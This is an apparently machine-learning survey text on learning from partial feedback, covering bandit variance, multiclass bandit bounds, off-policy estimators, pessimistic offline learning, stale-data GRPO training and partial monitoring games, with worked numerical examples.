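$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r(a)] = p(a)\cdot\frac{r(a)}{p(a)} + \big(1-p(a)\big)\cdot 0 = r(a).$$

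So the estimate is unbiased. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat r(a)] = p(a)\cdot\frac{r(a)^2}{p(a)^2} - r(a)^2 = r(a)^2\left(\frac{1}{p(a)} - 1\right),$$

which grows as $1/p(a)$. For an action worth 1, the variance is 1 if the learner picks it half the time, 9 if it picks it 10% of the time and 99 if it picks it 1% of the time. Averaging over more rounds reduces the variance in proportion, so a rare action needs far more rounds for the same accuracy.

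To evaluate a policy, the learner adds up $r/p$ over the rounds in which the policy would have made the same choice, where $r is the reward received and $p$ is the probability with which that choice was made, and divides by the number of all recorded rounds. It can do this even for policies that nobody has ever run. But if a policy would take actions that had no chance of being chosen, the record contains no rewards for those actions. This is the main obstacle to learning from data logged by another policy.

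Exp4, a standard algorithm for contextual bandits, builds on these estimates. It keeps a weight for every policy, draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and takes the action which that policy recommends. It then estimates the loss (one minus the reward) that each policy would have suffered and reduces the weights of those with high estimated losses. The usual analysis gives a regret of about $\sqrt{S\,T \log|\Pi|}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies and $S$ is a limit on the average squared loss estimate in a round. With full feedback the learner sees the actual losses, which are at most 1, so $S$ is at most 1. With bandit feedback, write $\ell(a)$ for the loss of action $a$. Then

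$$\sum_a p(a)\cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\hat \ell(a)^2\big] = \sum_a p(a)\cdot\frac{\ell(a)^2}{p(a)} = \sum_a \ell(a)^2 \le K.$$

The probabilities cancel, and what remains is one term for each action. This is where the number of actions enters the regret.

### What the missing scores cost

The minimax regret is the regret that the best possible algorithm can guarantee however unfavourable the rewards turn out to be. For a multi-armed bandit it is about $\sqrt{KT}$, and with full feedback on the same problem it is about $\sqrt{T \log K}$. Dividing by $T$ gives the average regret per round, and solving for $T$ shows how many rounds it takes to bring that average down to a given level. Ignoring constants, an average regret of 0.01 takes the following numbers of rounds:

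| Actions | Full feedback | Bandit feedback | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21,000 | 80,000 | 4 |
| 100 | 46,000 | 1,000,000 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 69,000 | 10,000,000 | 145 |
| 10,000 | 92,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,086 |

A rough counting argument gives the bandit rate. If a learner spreads $T$ rounds evenly over $K$ actions, each action gets $T/K$ trials, which is enough to detect only differences larger than about $\sqrt{K/T}$. Missing a difference of that size for $T$ rounds leads to a total regret of about $\sqrt{KT}$. With full feedback, the learner sees a score for every action in every round. One of many mediocre actions may still look good by luck, but allowing for this only puts $\log K$ in the rate where the bandit rate has $K$.

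### Hearing only "right" or "wrong"

Those rates allow for rewards of every kind. Classification is a cleaner test of how much harder bandit feedback makes learning, because the same problem exists in a supervised version. Each question has one correct label out of $K$. In the supervised version the learner hears the label after it has guessed, and in the bandit version it hears only "right" or "wrong". With two labels, the versions are identical, because "wrong" also reveals the label. (People who study classification usually speak of hypotheses rather than policies, and write $|H|$ for the number of hypotheses in the set $H$.)

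*Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) adapted the Perceptron, a classic supervised algorithm, to bandit feedback. The Perceptron keeps a set of weights for each label and guesses the label whose weights give the input the highest score. After a mistake, it adds the input to the weights of the correct label and subtracts it from the weights of the label it guessed. If the only feedback is that the guess was wrong, the algorithm can do the subtraction but not the addition, which requires the correct label.

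The Banditron makes the Perceptron's guess most of the time and a uniformly random guess with a small probability $\gamma$. When its guess is right, it divides the input by the probability of having made that guess and adds the result to that label's weights. On average, this equals the Perceptron's update. But when the Perceptron's guess would have been wrong, the typical squared size of the update is of order $K/\gamma$, so the updates are much noisier.

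Kakade and colleagues ran both algorithms on 673,768 news articles in four categories. The Perceptron ended with an error rate of 5.3% and the Banditron with 16.3%. The Banditron guessed at random 5% of the time, which can account for only about three of the eleven percentage points, so the rest must come from slower learning. At the end, the Banditron's error was still falling at a similar rate to the Perceptron's. The gap was much smaller on artificial data with nine categories and 5% of the labels corrupted, where the Banditron's error rate was 13% and the Perceptron's was 10%.

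The paper also describes a simpler algorithm that shows where a factor of $K$ comes from. Assume that one hypothesis in the set is always right. In each round, the learner takes a vote among the hypotheses it has not yet ruled out and guesses the most popular label. If the guess is wrong, it discards every hypothesis that voted for that label. The most popular of $K$ labels has at least $1/K$ of the votes, so each mistake removes at least that share of the remaining hypotheses, and the number of mistakes is at most $K \ln |H|$. If the learner were also told the correct label, it could discard the hypotheses that voted for any other label, which would remove at least half of those remaining after each mistake. With eight labels and 1,000 hypotheses, the learner is guaranteed to make at most 55 mistakes with bandit feedback and at most 9 with full feedback.

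*The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2018; first presented in 2013) extended this to every set of hypotheses, including infinite ones, by replacing $\ln|H|$ with the Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the questions and answers can force on the best deterministic learner when the learner gets full feedback and some hypothesis is perfect. If one hypothesis is perfect, bandit feedback multiplies the number of mistakes by at most about $K \log K$. If none is, it multiplies the worst-case regret by at most about $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors. The second case is no easier, because regret there grows as the square root of the number of rounds, so reaching the same average regret takes about $K$ times as many rounds.

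Some problems really do cause this many extra mistakes. If the answers to different questions are unrelated, the learner has to memorise them one at a time. With eight planets and a random order of guessing, it makes 3.5 wrong guesses on average before it finds the answer to a question, while a learner with full feedback is wrong at most once. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, removed the extra logarithm when one hypothesis is perfect, so the factor is at most proportional to $K$ if the learner can guess at random. A learner that can't may do worse, because an opponent who can predict its guesses can make them wrong. Being predictable can multiply the number of mistakes by about $K$ with bandit feedback, but by no more than 2 with full feedback.

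*Multiclass Online Learnability under Bandit Feedback* (2023) replaced $K$ in the regret with the largest number of different labels that the hypotheses give to any one question. If a system has 10,000 labels but its hypotheses never give more than five different labels to the same picture, five replaces 10,000 in the regret.

### When the number of labels drops out

For a decade, every known algorithm for the case without a perfect hypothesis had a regret that grew with $\sqrt{KT}$. The known proofs that this was necessary relied on questions with many correct labels. In *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, Erez and colleagues settled the matter for finite sets of hypotheses and questions with one correct label each. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax regret is

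$$\min\Big(|H| + \sqrt{T},\ \sqrt{KT \log |H|}\Big).$$

With 1,000 labels, 1,000 hypotheses and 100 million rounds, the first expression is 11,000 and the second about 830,000. The first is close to the regret under full feedback, $\sqrt{T} = 10{,}000$, and its term that grows with $T$ no longer depends on the number of labels.

The reason is the sum of squares in the analysis of Exp4. If every wrong label counts as a loss of 1, the sum is $K-1$. If the learner instead counts the right label as a gain of 1 and the others as 0, the sum falls to 1. The regret doesn't change, because this shifts every score in a round by the same amount. With gains, a wrong guess produces an estimate of zero for every hypothesis, so only right guesses change the weights.

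Exp4 can't exploit this by itself. If the learner tries a label with probability 1/1,000 and the label is right, the estimated gain is 1,000, and a single estimate that large can destabilize the weights. Erez and colleagues add a log-barrier penalty, which prevents the probability of any hypothesis from more than doubling in one round. The penalty has to apply to each hypothesis separately, which adds the term $|H|$ to the regret.

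For large sets of hypotheses, no algorithm can avoid this extra regret in every case. The proof uses $C$ equally common questions and a default answer that is right a third of the time on each. On one question, one other label is right two-thirds of the time. (The full proof spreads small probabilities over the remaining labels, so that every question has a right answer.) The learner doesn't know which question and label form this pair. It can always give the default answer, which adds about $T/C$ regret over $T$ rounds. Or it can search for the pair, but there are $CK$ possible pairs, each guess tests only one, and almost every guess gives up the default answer's one-in-three chance of being right.

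The worst number of questions is the one at which both strategies lose the same amount. With 1,000 labels and 100 million rounds, that number is about 316, and either strategy loses on the order of $\sqrt{KT}$, or about 316,000. A learner with full feedback would notice the hidden label after seeing its question a few times, regardless of its guesses.

This example needs one hypothesis for each possible pair, so it has $CK = 316{,}000$ hypotheses. The first expression in the formula stops being useful at about this size, which is small by machine learning standards, since a rule with 20 yes-or-no settings has more than a million versions. However, the lower bound only shows that some sets of this size are hard to learn. A large set with more helpful structure may be easier to learn, and Erez and colleagues leave open which properties matter.

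### When mistakes in training don't count

The hidden pair is costly because the learner keeps answering wrongly while it searches. Sample complexity does not count those mistakes. In *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification*, Erez and colleagues show that about

$$\left(K^9 + \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\right)\log\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

rounds are enough, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. With full feedback the figure is $\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{|H|}{\delta}$. The second term dominates as $\epsilon$ shrinks, which explains the constant factor mentioned earlier. It holds even for the large sets of hypotheses on which the regret remains $\sqrt{KT}$.

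The algorithm starts by guessing labels at random and keeps the examples it guessed correctly, since it now knows their labels. It uses these examples to choose a distribution over hypotheses. It then explores by drawing a hypothesis from this distribution and guessing the label that hypothesis predicts, while still guessing uniformly some of the time. With $K$ possible labels, uniform guessing is right with probability $1/K$, and its importance-weighted estimates have a variance of order $K$. With the new distribution, the algorithm guesses the right labels often enough that the variance is bounded by a constant for every hypothesis at once. After collecting data this way, it returns the hypothesis with the best estimated score.

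The hidden pair helps to explain why the factor of $K$ can disappear when no hypothesis is perfect but not when one is. The pair affects only one question in $C$, so missing it lowers accuracy by $1/(3C)$. If that is less than $\epsilon$, the learner can ignore the pair. Otherwise, $C$ is at most $1/(3\epsilon)$, and searching all $CK$ pairs takes on the order of $K/\epsilon$ rounds. When no hypothesis is perfect, even a learner with full feedback needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds to tell good hypotheses from slightly worse ones, which is more than the search takes when $\epsilon$ is below $1/K$. When some hypothesis is perfect, a learner with full feedback needs only about $1/\epsilon$ rounds, so the search takes about $K$ times as many.

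The term $K^9$ seriously limits the guarantee. With only eight labels it is 134 million, which is larger than $1/\epsilon^2$ unless the permitted error is below about 0.01%. The term may be an artefact of the proof. In their work on regret, Erez and colleagues show that some problems need about $K/\epsilon$ rounds, but this does not rule out an algorithm that needs only $K/\epsilon + 1/\epsilon^2$.

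For the case of a perfect hypothesis, the older upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of $K$. Hanneke and colleagues later closed this gap, up to logarithmic factors, for almost every set of hypotheses by counting alternatives. Suppose that three questions have 8, 2 and 5 possible labels and that the answers are independent of each other. In the theory of full feedback, the corresponding count is three, one for each unknown answer. The bandit DS dimension is instead the total number of alternatives to those answers, $7 + 1 + 4 = 12$, and the number of rounds needed is about this total divided by $\epsilon$. The lower bound rests on the fact that a learner who is told "right" or "wrong" $c$ times on one question, and then makes a final guess, can identify at most $c + 1$ different labels.

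Their algorithm, ListCascade, narrows the set of labels it guesses from in stages. It first guesses at random among all $K$ labels until it has enough correct answers to learn a rule that gives a shortlist of about $K/2$ labels for each question. It then guesses only from the shortlist, learns a rule that gives a list half as long, and repeats until one label remains for each question.

*Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2026) separates the rounds spent searching through labels from the rounds spent waiting for rare questions. A simple example has one common question and one rare one. If each hypothesis gives both questions the same label, the learner can search using only the common question, and after at most $K-1$ wrong guesses it knows both answers, however small $\epsilon$ is. If the hypotheses differ only on the rare question, the learner has to wait for that question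 to come up about $K$ times, which takes on the order of $K/\epsilon$ rounds.

They also studied how many more rounds a learner needs to be more certain of success. Reducing the failure probability $\delta$ often adds only about $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ rounds. But they constructed a set of hypotheses in $n$ groups where a wrong guess gives information only about the group it came from. The learner must then collect evidence against each group separately. Until $\log(1/\delta)$ reaches about $n$, this adds about $n\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ rounds. The bandit DS dimension doesn't capture this difference. At high confidence, one of their sets needs about $n$ times as many rounds as another with the same dimension.

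### Questions with several correct answers

These comparisons all assume that each question has one correct answer, so showing the learner that answer gives it full feedback. But a theorem can have many valid proofs, and a learner shown one of them doesn't find out which others are valid. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* that, in such cases, a learner can learn less from seeing one correct answer than from being told whether its own answer is correct.

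One of their examples has three labels and at most two correct ones per question. Under every hypothesis but one, label 1 is always correct, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. Under the remaining hypothesis, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. A learner with bandit feedback can guess 1 once, then keep answering 1 if the guess was correct or switch permanently to 2 if it wasn't. A learner that relies on demonstrations may have a teacher who never shows label 1. The resulting sequence of 2s and 3s fits both possibilities, so the learner can't determine whether 1 is correct, however many demonstrations it gets.

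Even where demonstrations are enough, a learner can need more demonstrations than right-or-wrong verdicts. Suppose each question has at most $\ell$ correct labels. For sets of hypotheses that a learner could master to within error $\epsilon$ using about $1/\epsilon$ verdicts, the worst-case number of demonstrations grows as $1/\epsilon^{\ell}$, up to logarithmic factors. With three correct labels, halving the error could take eight times as many demonstrations but only about twice as many verdicts. According to the paper, developers who fine-tune language models on one correct output per prompt use demonstrations of this kind.

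## Learning from records of earlier choices

A learner that can explore fills gaps in its data by trying the actions it knows little about, but many learners can't explore. A hospital with ten years of records can't go back and give its patients other treatments, and a company that runs a search engine may not want to test every idea for placing advertisements on its users to see whether it earns more. Live tests are also slow. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of the advertising system behind Microsoft's Bing, gives a couple of months as typical. These learners have to learn from a log that lists situations, the action taken in each, and the reward that followed. Researchers call this offline learning. The feedback is still bandit feedback, but another policy chose the actions, so the learner can't control which rewards it sees.

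### One outcome per case

Statisticians knew about this problem before machine learning researchers began working on it. Suppose that a patient would recover with or without surgery. Surgery then has no effect on that patient, but nobody can observe this, because the patient either has the operation or doesn't. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". One way around it is to assume that cases are alike, as people do when they flick a light switch twice and conclude that it controls the lamp. The other is to estimate an average effect by comparing some patients who had the operation with others who didn't.

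The second method goes wrong when whoever chose the treatments had reasons related to the result. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with success rates for two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and removal through a small puncture in the skin:

| | All patients | Small stones | Large stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surgery** | 78% (273 of 350) | 93% (81 of 87) | 73% (192 of 263) |
| **Puncture** | 83% (289 of 350) | 87% (234 of 270) | 69% (55 of 80) |

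The puncture has a higher success rate overall but a lower one for each kind of patient, because doctors mostly gave it to people with small stones, who tend to do well under either treatment. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones. If all 700 had received surgery, and it had succeeded at the table's rate for each stone size, 83% would have recovered, against 78% with the puncture, which is almost exactly the reverse of the original overall figures.

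This correction works if stone size is the only thing that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. If the doctors also steered frail patients away from surgery, and the records don't include frailty, the corrected figures are wrong too. More records of the same kind won't help. Choosing treatments at random removes the problem, because the choice then doesn't depend on stone size, frailty or anything else about the patient.

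### Inverse propensity and its refinements

Write $\mu(a \mid x)$ for the probability that the old policy took action $a$ in situation $x$, which statisticians call the propensity, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the same probability under the policy we want to evaluate. Record $k$ gets the weight $w_k = \pi(a_k \mid x_k)/\mu(a_k \mid x_k)$. The inverse propensity estimate of the new policy's average reward is the importance weighting of the previous section applied to a log of $n$ records:

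$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, r_k.$$

The kidney-stone correction is an example of this method. Surgeons operated on 87 of the 357 patients with small stones, so the correction counts each of those 87 as about 4.1 patients. The estimate is unbiased if the propensities are correct, if $x$ includes everything that affected both the choice and the reward, and if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one would take.

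The weights average 1 in expectation, but in any actual log they average somewhat more or less. The self-normalized estimate divides by their real total:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, r_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The self-normalized estimate needs the same assumptions as the plain one and has a small bias, which vanishes as the log grows, but it always stays within the range of the observed rewards. This matters most when a learner searches a large set of policies for the one with the highest estimate. In an example adapted from Swaminathan and Joachims's *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, a system chooses uniformly at random among 1,000 answers and receives a reward of 2 for the right one and 1 for any other. If no question appears twice in the log, some policy repeats every logged answer. All its weights are 1,000, so its plain estimate is at least 1,000,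 although no policy can average more than 2. A learner using the plain estimate will therefore pick that policy over the best one. The self-normalized estimate for the same policy is the average logged reward.

A learner can also fit a rule $\hat r(x,a)$ that predicts the reward of any action, and average its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. This direct method needs no propensities, but it is only as good as the predictions, and the rule will have fitted mainly the actions that the old policy favoured. The doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

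$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\hat r(x_k,\pi) + w_k\big(r_k - \hat r(x_k,a_k)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat r(x_k,\pi)$ is the predicted reward averaged over the new policy's actions. Its bias vanishes if either the predictions or the propensities are right. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, showed that when both are slightly wrong, the two errors multiply. Suppose that an action's true average reward is 0.5, the rule predicts 0.6, and the true propensity is 90% of the recorded one. The direct method is then off by 0.1 and inverse propensity by 0.05, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. None of this protects against an unrecorded cause such as frailty, which can spoil the propensities and the predictions together.

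Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine classification data sets. For each example, they revealed the score of one randomly chosen label and hid the rest. They then used the hidden scores to check every estimate against the true value. The direct method had by far the largest bias. The doubly robust estimates were closer to the true values than the inverse propensity estimates, and policies trained on them were considerably more accurate.

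### Ten thousand records, a hundred of them useful

Suppose a log covers 10,000 patients, the old policy chose option B at random 1% of the time, and B succeeds for half the patients. To estimate how well always choosing B would do, we give a weight of 100 to each of the roughly 100 records with B and a weight of zero to the rest.

The plain estimate is therefore the number of successes with B divided by 100. A record contains a success with B with probability 0.005, so the estimate has a standard error of

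$$\frac{\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.005 \times 0.995}}{100} \approx 0.07.$$

The self-normalized estimate is the share of successes among the B records, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/100} = 0.05$. The plain estimate has a larger standard error because it also varies with how often the old policy happened to choose B. If the old policy chose B 120 times, with 60 successes, the plain estimate is 60% and the self-normalized one is 50%. If the old policy had always chosen B, the standard error would have been $\sqrt{0.25/10{,}000} = 0.005$. Reaching that accuracy from the log would take about a million records with the self-normalized estimate and about two million with the plain one.

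A reward predictor helps only as far as the outcome is predictable. If success with B is a coin toss for every patient, a perfect predictor says 0.5 each time, and the doubly robust estimate does no better than self-normalizing. If B cures everyone with a certain gene and nobody else, and the records include the gene, a perfect predictor recovers the full accuracy:

| Standard error of B's estimated value | Success is a coin toss | Success depends on a recorded gene |
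|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Self-normalized | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Doubly robust, perfect predictor | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Old policy always chose B | 0.005 | 0.005 |

But this log has only a hundred examples of B to train the predictor on.

### Actions the log never tried

If the old policy never chose an option C, the log would be the same whether C would have cured every patient or none, so no calculation on the log can separate the two cases. A reward predictor will still produce a number for C, but that number comes from the predictor's assumptions about how C resembles the other options. The same problem arises for some patients when the old policy follows a strict rule. If every patient with large stones has surgery, the records contain no evidence of how the puncture would have worked for them.

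Another problem is that rarely tried actions can look far better than they are. Suppose the log has 9,990 records of drug A, which works half the time, and one record for each of ten other drugs, which work a quarter of the time. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten worked in its only record, and a learner that picks the highest observed average will then choose such a drug over A. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, proved that a longer log does not always solve this problem. For any log size of 500 records or more, there is a problem in which the best action makes up more than 90% of the log and this learner still loses nearly 0.3 in expected reward.

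With only a log, the learner can't try the lucky drug again, so the usual remedy is pessimism. The learner subtracts from each action's average a penalty that shrinks with the number of records, and picks the action with the highest result:

$$\mathrm{LCB}_a = \bar r_a - b_a, \qquad b_a = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N_a}}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of actions, $N_a$ the number of records with action $a$, and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. This is the upper confidence bound algorithm with the sign of the bonus reversed. With $\delta = 0.01$, drug A scores about 0.48, and a drug with one success in one trial scores $-0.96$.

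With high probability, every action's true average lies within $b_a$ of its observed average. The chosen action is then worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least the best action's lower bound. If $a$ is the best action, that lower bound is at most $2b_a$ below its true value. The loss therefore depends on how well the log covers the best action, however poorly it covers the others. If a fraction $1/C$ of the $N$ records contain the best action, the loss is about $\sqrt{C/N}$, up to a logarithmic factor. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes the same change in data requirements for longer tasks. Methods that use their estimates without a pessimistic correction need data covering every policy they might consider, while pessimistic methods need data covering only the policy they are meant to match.

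A pessimistic learner can't find a good action that the log barely contains, so it can only do about as well as the best policy the log covers. Pessimism also isn't always the best way to use a log. Rashidinejad and colleagues found that when one action is best everywhere and makes up more than half the records, copying the most common action has an error that shrinks exponentially with $N$, far faster than the pessimistic guarantee. But when the best action depends on the situation, copying can keep making mistakes in some situations however large $N$ is, while the pessimistic learner's error shrinks at close to the best possible rate.

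### Fixed preference data and stale outputs

Developers who train a language model on a fixed set of human preferences are learning from a log. The situations are prompts, the actions are responses that some earlier model wrote, and the feedback is a person's choice between them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed a simplified version in which the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of a response. They constructed cases in which fitting the reward in the standard way and then picking the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. A pessimistic version marks down responses unlike those in the data, and its loss shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$ with $n$ comparisons, provided the data cover good responses. They suggest that developers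 can get a similar effect by penalizing the model during training for moving away from its starting point, as many already do.

Reinforcement learning produces a second kind of log. A model writes responses, a program scores them, and a trainer updates the model. If the trainer waits for the slowest response in each batch, expensive hardware sits idle, so many systems let the model keep writing during training. The trainer therefore receives responses that an older copy of the model wrote. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the lag that builds up during writing from the lag that builds up while finished responses wait in a queue. Strictly limiting the lag makes hardware sit idle again.

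This should be an easy case of offline learning, since the system can record the propensities and the old copy closely resembles the new one. The standard algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. It corrects for the difference between the copies with an importance weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), because the weight of a whole response would be a product of thousands of ratios. It also clips the weights, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, which limits their variance but introduces bias.

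A short lag seems to do little harm. In the logs of *DORA* (2026), a training system that allows a lag of up to three versions, fresh responses were correct 58.9% of the time and responses one version old 55.6%. But the stale responses were also 47% longer. Hard problems need long answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the model is updated, so difficulty confounds the comparison, as stone size did for the surgeons. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap disappeared. *DORA* measures difficulty by the share of correct responses, however, which partly guarantees that result. A separate calculation is more convincing: the model improved by only 0.11 points per step, so a copy three steps old should be at most 0.34 points worse. Both arguments are about the quality of the stale responses, not the effect of training on them.

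Longer lags measurably harm training. *GAC* (2026) compared training methods on seven reasoning benchmarks. An eight-billion-parameter model averaged 53.8% when trained on fresh data. At a lag of 16, existing methods designed for old data ended 4 to 5 points lower, while the paper's correction reached 53.7%. At a lag of 32, plain GRPO collapsed. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that accuracy fell for every algorithm it tested as the number of updates per batch of responses rose from 4 to 16. This happened even though the paper's test accepted 80% to 95% of the tokens as ones the current model might have written.

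The harm from stale data may come from a small share of it. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that widening the clipping range to between 0 and 5 restored fast early learning from very stale responses, so these responses still contained useful information. Training became unstable when updates further lowered the probability of tokens that came from below-average responses and that the current model had already become unlikely to write.

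The size of each update matters as much as the lag, since a lag of 16 small updates may change a model less than a lag of four large ones. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of updates between refreshes of the copy that writes the responses. On two small Llama models, doubling the interval between refreshes roughly halved the largest learning rate at which training stayed stable. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate about doubled the number of updates before the collapse. If reward climbs for longer after a developer lowers the learning rate, the change may therefore have prevented a collapse or only delayed it.

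## Feedback that does not reveal the result

The logs in the previous section had gaps, but every record included the reward of the action taken. Many learners don't receive that reward. A spam filter that deletes a message gets no feedback on whether the message was legitimate unless someone checks the deleted mail. A person who rates an AI system's report on its own work may not know what the system did.

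Researchers call these problems partial monitoring. In *Partial monitoring*, Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013) describe such a problem as a game with two tables, each with a row for every action and a column for every outcome. One table lists the losses and the other lists the signals the learner receives. The learner knows both tables in advance. In each round it picks a row while the environment picks a column. It then sees the signal, but not the column or the loss. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single action.

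The learner has full feedback if, whichever action it takes, every outcome produces a different signal, and bandit feedback if the signal is the loss itself. *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (Benslimane, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also treats both in a single model but, unlike partial monitoring, requires that the learner can always work out the loss from its own decision.

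### Tasting apples and paying for labels

In *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992), Helmbold, Littlestone and Long study a learner that accepts or rejects each item and finds out the right response only when it accepts. A bank, for example, sees whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. In *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011), Antos, Bartók and colleagues describe the problem using apples. An orchard can sell an apple or taste it. It loses 1 if it sells a rotten apple or tastes a healthy one, because it can't sell an apple it has tasted.

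| | Loss if rotten | Loss if healthy | Signal if rotten | Signal if healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sell** | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| **Taste** | 0 | 1 | "rotten" | "healthy" |

An orchard that sells every apple without tasting any could keep selling rotten ones forever. But tasting an apple reveals the losses of both selling and tasting in that round, and the best achievable regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, as it does with bandit feedback.

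Antos and colleagues compare this with an email filter that can ask the user for the correct label but incurs the same penalty for asking as for making a mistake.

| | Loss if spam | Loss if legitimate | Signal if spam | Signal if legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mark as spam** | 0 | 1 | none | none |
| **Mark as legitimate** | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| **Ask the user** | 1 | 1 | "spam" | "legitimate" |

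Here the regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, because the only informative action is never the best one. If the two actions worth considering differ by $\Delta$ in average loss, finding out which is better takes about $1/\Delta^2$ informative rounds. In the orchard, an informative round is a taste, which adds at most $\Delta$ to the regret, so finding out adds about $1/\Delta$ in total. For the filter, an informative round is a question, which adds about half a mistake more than a guess does, since a guess is wrong about half the time when the two guesses are nearly equally good. Finding out therefore adds about $1/(2\Delta^2)$ to the filter's regret.

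Either learner could instead stop investigating and risk a regret of $\Delta T$. The worst-case gap $\Delta$ makes the regret from investigating equal to the regret from stopping, and is about $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the orchard and $1/T^{1/3}$ for the filter. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret at these gaps is about 1,000 for the orchard and 10,000 for the filter.

In *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) vary the loss $c$ that a spam filter incurs when it answers "don't know" and learns the correct label. The regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ if $c > 1/2$, but only as $\sqrt{T}$ if $0 < c \leq 1/2$. If $c$ is below 1/2, "don't know" is the best action when spam and legitimate mail are about equally common, so the filter never has to make a close decision between two uninformative guesses.

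### Four rates and nothing in between

Every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has one of four growth rates:

| Type of game | Minimax regret | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One action is best whatever the outcome |
| Easy | $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors | Locally observable |
| Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | Globally but not locally observable |
| Hopeless | $T$ | Not globally observable |

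For example, no finite game has regret that grows as $T^{0.6}$ or $T^{0.9}$. Antos and colleagues proved nearly all of this for games with two outcomes, and Bartók and colleagues extended it to any finite number of outcomes. Both proofs left out some games with an action that is never the only best choice but may still provide useful information. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the theorem by covering these games.

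A game is globally observable if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two worthwhile actions by combining the signals from all its actions, including bad ones. For actions $a$ and $b$, this means that there is a number $v(c, \text{signal})$ for each action $c$ and signal such that, for every outcome $j$,

$$\sum_{c} v(c, H_{cj}) = L_{aj} - L_{bj},$$

where $L$ is the table of losses and $H$ the table of signals. In the email game, let $v$ be $-1$ when the user answers "spam", $+1$ when the user answers "legitimate", and zero for the other two actions. The sum is then the loss of marking a message as spam minus the loss of marking it as legitimate. A learner that chooses actions at random can divide $v$ by the probability of the action it took, which is importance weighting again, and average the results.

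Local observability is stricter. It applies to any two actions whose regions, meaning the outcome frequencies at which each is best, share a border where the two tie. The learner must be able to estimate the difference between these actions from their own signals, or from the signals of other actions that tie with them everywhere on that border. The orchard problem meets this condition because tasting is one of its two actions. The spam filter problem doesn't, because its two guesses tie when half the mail is spam and neither produces a signal.

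Pricing is a less obvious case. A vendor sets a price, and the buyer accepts it if it is no higher than a secret maximum. The vendor sees only whether the buyer accepts. In Bartók and colleagues' version, a sale costs the vendor the difference between the buyer's maximum and the price, and a refusal costs a fixed amount. For example, the possible prices might be 1, 2 and 3, and a refusal might cost 2. If half the buyers would pay at most 1 and the other half at most 3, the average loss is 1 at a price of 1 or 3, and 1.5 at a price of 2.

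Now suppose that a few of the buyers who refuse to pay 3 would have paid 2. A price of 1 is then slightly worse than a price of 3, but sales at those two prices do not change. To detect the change, the vendor has to try a price of 2, at an extra loss of nearly 0.5 each time. The game is therefore globally but not locally observable, and regret grows as $T^{2/3}$.

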